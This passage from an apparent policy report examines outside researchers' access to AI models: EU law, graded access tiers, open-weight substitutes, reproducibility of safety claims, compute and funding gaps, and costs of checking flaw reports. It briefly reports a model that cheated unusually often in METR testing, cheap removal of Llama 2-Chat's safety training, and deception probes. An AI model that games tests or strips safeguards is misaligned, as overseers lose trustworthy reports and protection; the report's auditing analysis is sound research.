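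It is unclear whether the law covers ordinary chats or only searches. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service. They argue that the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, told Politico that the chatbot poses risks that the strictest duties don't cover, according to Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač*.

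A request for conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web for a child's dose would therefore have a better chance than a request for all conversations about doses. If regulators accept the broader reading, the law could give researchers the first legal route to such records. These rules still wouldn't cover the pharmacy's own chatbot, because it has far fewer than 45 million users.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, has already used vetted access under this law to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. But that investigation concerns an established search engine. A briefing that includes *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026) stresses that much depends on how the rules are applied to ChatGPT, which works very differently.

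### Wide access or graded access

Supporters of wide access argue that more people with different knowledge will find more flaws, and that nobody should need the developer's approval to check its claims. Developers object that access can expose trade secrets, help competitors copy a model and help criminals misuse it.

These risks exist even with black-box access. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which people used ordinary queries to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train another model on its answers. Deeper access adds to the risk because word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a malicious evaluator could use a version without safety training to plan a cyberattack.

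Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks. An evaluator can study activations through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Other industries routinely use temporary accounts, full activity logs and supervised rooms for reading documents. These measures take staff time, which may be a bigger obstacle for a small developer than for OpenAI or Google.

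In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose grading access by how dangerous a system could be. Anyone could download simple models for learning. Users would have to register to use more capable models for research, with stricter conditions as capability rose. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and nobody outside the developer could download their weights. They want independent bodies to assign models to these tiers, and would give auditors a separate form of access to the upper two tiers.

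The proposal would make misuse easier to trace, but fewer people would look for flaws in the models that could do the most harm. It would work better if ordinary users could still put questions to a public version of each model while vetted researchers examined its internals. Otherwise, few people outside the chosen organisations could notice when a model gives a wrong dose.

The lie-detection results suggest a compromise in which a developer could reveal only one hidden layer, if that layer gives most of the benefit. This would work less well for swapped answers, where the layer closest to the input also helped. Rules should therefore base access on what an auditor needs for a particular question, instead of setting one level for every audit.

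### Open-weight models as substitutes

Researchers who can't inspect the internals of a proprietary model can download an open-weight one. If they can afford the computing power, they can examine every activation, retrain the model and repeat a test on exactly the same version years later. No company can suspend their accounts. Goyal and colleagues could compare levels of access to four language models because the weights of all four were public.

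According to Charnock and colleagues, white-box methods had proved most useful on open models, and as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not tried them on closed ones. OpenAI's later agreement with Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, may change this.

A flaw in an open-weight model doesn't prove that a closed model has it too. The two may have different training data, and the closed product has its own filters and hidden instructions. Even among the four open models, the probes' results varied considerably. Researchers can use an open model to find a possible flaw and develop a test, but they need to run the test on the closed one. Downloading the weights doesn't give researchers the training data or any record of how people use the model.

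Releasing weights makes it easier to remove safeguards. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Researchers can learn little about such altered copies by evaluating the original model. Developers therefore have reason to be cautious about releasing the weights of the most dangerous models, but keeping weights secret also prevents most outsiders from checking a developer's claims about its model.

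### Repeating a laboratory's safety tests

A developer might announce that its model answers 99% of questions about children's doses safely. Nobody else can check that claim without the questions, the marking rules and the exact version of the model. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "evidential inversion", because the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. For example, a claim that a model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons rarely comes with the full test procedure or the threshold for counting help as dangerous.

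They give Claude Mythos Preview as an example from a comparatively open developer. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations. But Anthropic redacted important sections and relied heavily on internal methods, so other researchers couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to sort such claims into three tiers:

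| Tier | What researchers must share | What they can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everything needed to repeat the test | The full result |
| Controlled | The sensitive material with a confidential panel, and a summary with the public | A strong but qualified result |
| Restricted | The reasons why even a panel can't see the material | Background only, not evidence that a model is safe to release |

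The developer in the example could publish its questions about doses without much risk and show its prompts about biological weapons only to the panel. The proposal doesn't force anyone to publish dangerous material, but it stops them from basing a strong claim on evidence that no outsider has examined.

Its main weakness is that a conference can set rules only for papers submitted to it. Developers usually publish their safety claims on their own websites, where no reviewer can reject them. Governments and large customers would have more influence than a conference if they refused to rely on claims from the restricted tier.

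Publishing the test would also be of little use if the model were no longer available. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that outside researchers keep access to the same version after a developer has replaced it. A researcher could then run the old and new versions side by side to see whether the developer had fixed the wrong doses.

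## Compute, credits and money for research outside the laboratories

A researcher can download a model's weights for free but still needs enough chips to run the model. The leading laboratories have hundreds of times as many chips as most public research computers. How much this gap matters depends on the experiment. Some published safety tests cost a few thousand dollars to repeat, while training even a fairly small model can cost ten times as much.

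### The gap in computing power

AI models mostly run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Analysts often measure compute in units of one NVIDIA GPU, the H100, so a chip that does twice as much work counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five laboratories used in December 2025. The table compares these estimates with figures for research computers, mostly from the State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, an investor's compilation of published figures. The figure for Harvard comes from the Kempner Institute itself, and the figure for the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which shares computers among researchers, comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

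| User or computer | GPUs | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany (partly EU-funded) | 23,536 | |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | |
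| NAIRR pilot, US, at its start | About 5,000 | |
| Kempner Institute, Harvard | 1,144 | |

The figures for the laboratories and NAIRR are in H100-equivalents. The others count actual GPUs, most of them similar to an H100.

OpenAI therefore had about 320 times as much compute as Isambard-AI and 74 times as much as JUPITER. About half of OpenAI's compute served customers, so the ratios for research alone would be about half as large. But the public computers have other users too. CSET noted that many of the NAIRR pilot's machines were near capacity and in use for research unrelated to AI, and that most weren't available to the pilot all year.

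According to Epoch AI, the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold, so the ratio of private to public capacity increased by half each year.

Much of the private capacity belongs to companies that rent it out. The estimates for the five laboratories add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were operating worldwide. A university with enough money could rent some of the rest, but *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers in April 2024 and found that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Cloud budgets are rare partly because buying hardware is cheaper in the long run. A machine with eight A100s, an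 older NVIDIA chip, cost less than $200,000 to own but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

Averages don't show how much access to GPUs varies between researchers. In an earlier survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 88% of participants had access to less than 10% of the GPUs, while 15 people had access to 86%.

Access to GPUs also differs between countries. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues found that Switzerland planned to provide 10,000 H100s for its universities, while a respondent in Oman said that GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East. Australian universities averaged 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users of their research computers, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). In *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), a university teacher says that the institution can't afford enough GPUs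 and that most of its PCs are too old for modern models. Researchers there could still use an ordinary computer to question a hosted chatbot in Bengali, but they would struggle to find out why it gave a wrong answer.

### People and grants

Universities also lose many of the people who could do this research. Hatheway's opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and attributes this to pay that universities can't match. Companies can also outspend governments. In 2021, Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government allocated to academic AI research outside defence, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

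Public money has become harder to win. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, although its total funding held steady. The success rate for applications fell from 26% to 19%. Meanwhile, research spending at the best-funded tenth of computing departments rose from at least $28.5 million to at least $45.5 million in a year, while spending near the bottom hardly changed.

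Allen and Taufer also describe a cycle that keeps this going. Richer universities employ people to help write proposals and give researchers time off teaching, so they win more grants, which pay for more of this support. At a 19% success rate, a researcher needs about five applications for each grant. If each application took 60 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, winning one grant would take over 300 hours.

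### What it costs to repeat one experiment

Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiment on open-weight models gives an idea of the cost of safety research. Suppose a university group wants to repeat it on a model with 72 billion parameters, the largest in the original study, and then on one with a trillion.

The group first needs enough memory. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up 144 GB, so it would fit on four H100s, which have 80 GB each, with room for the calculations. The larger model takes up 1,000 GB even at one byte per parameter, so the group would need 16 H100s in two linked machines. A few thousand short replies might take less than a day to generate, but setting up the software, correcting mistakes and repeating runs could easily take a week. Large cloud companies have recently charged about $3 to $7 an hour for each H100.

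| | 72 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 4 | 16 |
| GPU-hours in a week | 672 | 2,688 |
| Cost at $4 an hour | $2,688 | $10,752 |
| Cost at $3–$7 an hour | $2,016–$4,704 | $8,064–$18,816 |

Many academics could run the smaller version without renting, because four 80 GB A100s would also hold the model. The larger version would have to run as one job across several machines. In the 2024 survey, 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster couldn't do this, so they would have to rent.

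Free computing time could cover some of this. Voltage Park, a company that rents out GPUs, says it is giving the NAIRR Pilot a million H100-hours (*5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, 2025). If the pilot's roughly 900 research teams and educators shared them equally, each would get about 1,100 hours, enough for the smaller version but not the larger. Credits for querying OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would not help with either version, because the group needs to run an open model on chips it controls.

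Training a model from scratch costs far more. Suppose researchers suspect that the pharmacy's chatbot gives wrong doses because its training data contained too few leaflets on children's medicines. To test this directly, they could train two models on data that differs only in the number of these leaflets. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training a model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 69 days on four H100 GPUs. At $4 an hour for each GPU, that is about $26,500 per model, or $53,000 for the pair. A result from such small models might not apply to the chatbot.

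As a result, academic groups often skip controlled experiments of this kind. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an image model released in 2021. Researchers at first attributed its success mainly to its training objective, and it took about three years for more careful experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought. A mistaken explanation of a safety flaw could last as long, and developers might meanwhile try to fix the wrong thing.

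### Public computers and their limits

The NAIRR pilot opened in January 2024 to give US researchers free use of computers, data and models from government and industry. It has served about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre that will turn the pilot into a lasting service.

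That money pays for staff, a website and user support. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, it can't pay for research projects or new machines, so researchers will still depend on chips that agencies and companies contribute. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that NAIRR also has no permanent basis in law, although senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to give it one.

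NSF's regional AI hub programme has the same limit. NSF plans to spend about $100 million on up to ten hubs, each receiving $4 million to $12 million over five years, according to CC Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026). NSF's money covers coordination and training, while states, universities, companies and charities must supply the computers. Regions with rich partners will probably find it easier to supply them.

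NSF invested $20 million in Nexus, a supercomputer at Georgia Tech that will reserve at least 90% of its capacity for researchers across the country, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer*. Applicants go through peer review, and AI safety researchers will compete with people working on drugs, energy and robotics.

Use of NSF's nationally shared computers has been concentrated at the most research-intensive US universities. From 2014 to 2023, their researchers made up about 71% of users and used about three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. The NSF award that funds ACCESS, the programme that allocates time on these machines, ends in 2027.

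Europe has focused more on large public machines, such as JUPITER. The State of AI Report lists other European systems, including one in Bologna with over 8,000 newer GPUs, but many are still only planned. The US Department of Energy has announced two machines at Argonne National Laboratory, one with 100,000 GPUs and one with 10,000, though Argonne says both are still in the planning stages. The larger one would greatly narrow the gap with the AI laboratories if their compute stopped growing, but OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

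More public machines will help outside researchers find flaws only if some of their computing time goes to people who test models. Reserving just 1% of Isambard-AI's GPUs for a year would provide about 477,000 GPU-hours, enough to repeat the trillion-parameter experiment more than 170 times.

### What happens after a laboratory awards access

Laboratories also give researchers free or cheap use of their models. Anthropic, for instance, has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, studied the public terms of ten access programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of them, a public agency ran one (NAIRR), and universities or groups of universities ran three. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, had an AI model classify the terms twice, in separate passes that sometimes disagreed:

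| What the public terms say | Programmes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| State at least one condition for applicants | 9 |
| Accept only certain types of institution | 5 |
| Don't state how long access lasts | 6 |
| Report no measure of use or results | 7 |
| Don't state who is liable for how the access is used | 5 or 7 |
| Don't clearly let the winner start work without further action by their institution | 8 or 9 |

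Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements for universities but found only three. The programmes usually gave information about who could apply, but much less about what happened after an award. The last row includes unclear cases, so it doesn't show that eight or nine programmes actually delay researchers.

One award, a 25-seat workspace for a researcher's laboratory group, ran into trouble. Under university policy, staff were supposed to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. The researcher asked permission for supervised students to use the workspace with public scientific information, and received an automated ticket but no substantive reply from the university in the next 18 days.

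This is a single case, reported by Lavinda, the researcher who won the award. She doesn't name the university, and her account is the only evidence for the date of the request. The university may have been considering the request internally. Still, the case shows how a laboratory can count 25 seats as awarded while the group waits to use them. The standard term was a year in all four programmes that stated a duration, so an 18-day delay would use up about 5% of it.

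Lavinda recommends that programmes publish how many awards are used at all, how long this takes and whether the work continues after, say, 90 days. Universities could help by saying who decides and by what date to expect an answer. For safety research, the programmes could also publish how many flaws the winners reported.

### Whether credits influence what researchers study

A laboratory that hands out credits could influence research without making demands, because it can choose applicants whose questions it likes, and applicants can guess which questions those are. Hatheway argues that reliance on companies' compute "shapes what questions get asked". *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* claims there is already evidence of an effect on the focus of safety research.

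Much of the other evidence is opinion. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), several safety and ethics researchers doubted the rigour or neutrality of companies' research. One pointed out that companies have a business reason to make their models look robust. But interviewees also valued the companies' data on how people use their products, and one thought the AI safety community was prejudiced against work from universities.

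METR receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with, according to Hatheway, yet it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often. In this case, the credits didn't prevent an unfavourable finding, though they could still affect which tests METR chooses to run.

Public funding also influences what researchers study. Allen and Taufer think academics who need grants for promotion may reasonably study what funders will pay for instead of what they consider most important. A researcher who replaced company credits with a government grant might just adapt their work to a different funder's priorities.

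Credits can also skew a database, because they usually pay for queries to the donor's own models and researchers will tend to test those models more. If one developer gave credits to 200 groups and its rival gave none, the database would probably contain more flaw reports about the first developer's models, even if they were safer.

A good test would compare researchers who narrowly won credits with those who narrowly missed out, to see whether the two groups' topics and conclusions differed over the next few years. Laboratories would have to release their lists of applicants and scores. Nobody outside the companies can run this test yet, because most programmes don't report whether winners used their awards.

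Laboratories could let an outside body choose which researchers receive their credits. NAIRR already distributes credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026). If a public body selects the projects, researchers have less reason to please the company, although the company can still stop donating credits.

### The case for spending on safety inside the laboratories

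Some people think extra compute for safety would do the most good inside the laboratories, where staff can study unreleased models, search real conversations and change how the next model is trained. The laboratories also have much more compute than outside researchers. One percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,400 H100-equivalents, more than three times Isambard-AI's total.

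Several proposals would therefore set aside part of a laboratory's compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) cites a call by Bengio and others for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan models a laboratory that starts with 50% of its compute on making models more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe begins at 75%, moving compute from customers to safety early reduces it to 51%. The starting figures are assumptions and the 51% follows from them, so they don't measure what any laboratory spends or what safety research achieves.

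Outsiders have little way to check that a laboratory keeps such a promise. Gan acknowledges that it is hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and that one can advance the other. It also matters whether a laboratory promises a share of its current compute or of its future compute. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a research programme on controlling superintelligent AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2023. A fifth of that would be about 1.2% of what OpenAI had two years later, though the pledge may also have included chips on order.

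Research inside a laboratory can't replace an outside check on the laboratory's claims. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that researchers may have formal academic freedom but lack the means to investigate the systems that affect public life. Many useful checks are cheap. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at roughly $50 billion, and at that rate the trillion-parameter experiment would cost about as much as seven seconds of OpenAI's compute. That money would hardly change OpenAI's research, but it could pay for a test that outsiders otherwise couldn't run.

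*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that greater computing power seemed to help researchers win citations but didn't guarantee them, and that some groups with little compute wrote highly cited papers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about papers at leading language-processing conferences. Citations are a poor measure of how much research improves safety, since a report that gets a dangerous flaw fixed may never be cited.

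It therefore makes sense to fund both kinds of research. Work on unreleased models has to happen inside the laboratories or with their permission. A fairly small public budget could pay outsiders to repeat experiments and look for flaws in released models.

### What it would cost to check a database's reports

People who use this compute to find flaws will send reports, and somebody has to pay to check them. The NVD gives a rough idea of the cost for software. Figures from NIST and the inspector general imply that the NVD had about $7.6 million in the 2023 financial year and analysed at most about 29,000 records. That is at least about $260 per record, for analysis that did not include trying to reproduce the bugs.

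Suppose an AI database receives 10,000 reports a year, and a first look eliminates 7,000 as duplicates, spam or too vague to test. Checkers then rerun the other 3,000. As with the wrong doses, they need about 60 answers to test a claimed failure rate of 5%, or 300 for a claimed rate of 1%. The other figures here are guesses:

| Task | If every claimed rate is 5% | If every claimed rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
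| First look: 15 minutes per report at $60 an hour | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Queries to the models: 1 cent per answer | $1,800 | $9,000 |
| Expert judgement: 1 minute per answer at $100 an hour | $300,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Contacting developers and writing the record: 3 hours at $60 an hour | $540,000 | $540,000 |
| Total | $991,800 | $2,199,000 |

The database would thus cost about $1 million to $2.2 million a year, not counting software, offices or legal advice. Each report that checkers rerun would cost about $330 to $730. If AI-written spam added another 20,000 reports, the first look alone would cost $300,000 more.

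Expert judgement is the obvious place to save money. An AI model could judge all 300 answers and pass 30 to a pharmacist, including some it considered correct. This would cut the expert's bill by 90%, but whoever runs the database would have to check regularly that the model wasn't missing wrong doses.

Some reports would need much more compute. To confirm a flaw inside a trillion-parameter open-weight model, checkers might have to rent 16 H100s at a total of $64 an hour. A hundred such reports a year, each taking a day to check, would add about $154,000.

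For ordinary reports, though, queries make up less than 1% of the total cost. Free credits from the laboratories would therefore save the database very little, and it would mostly need money for salaries.
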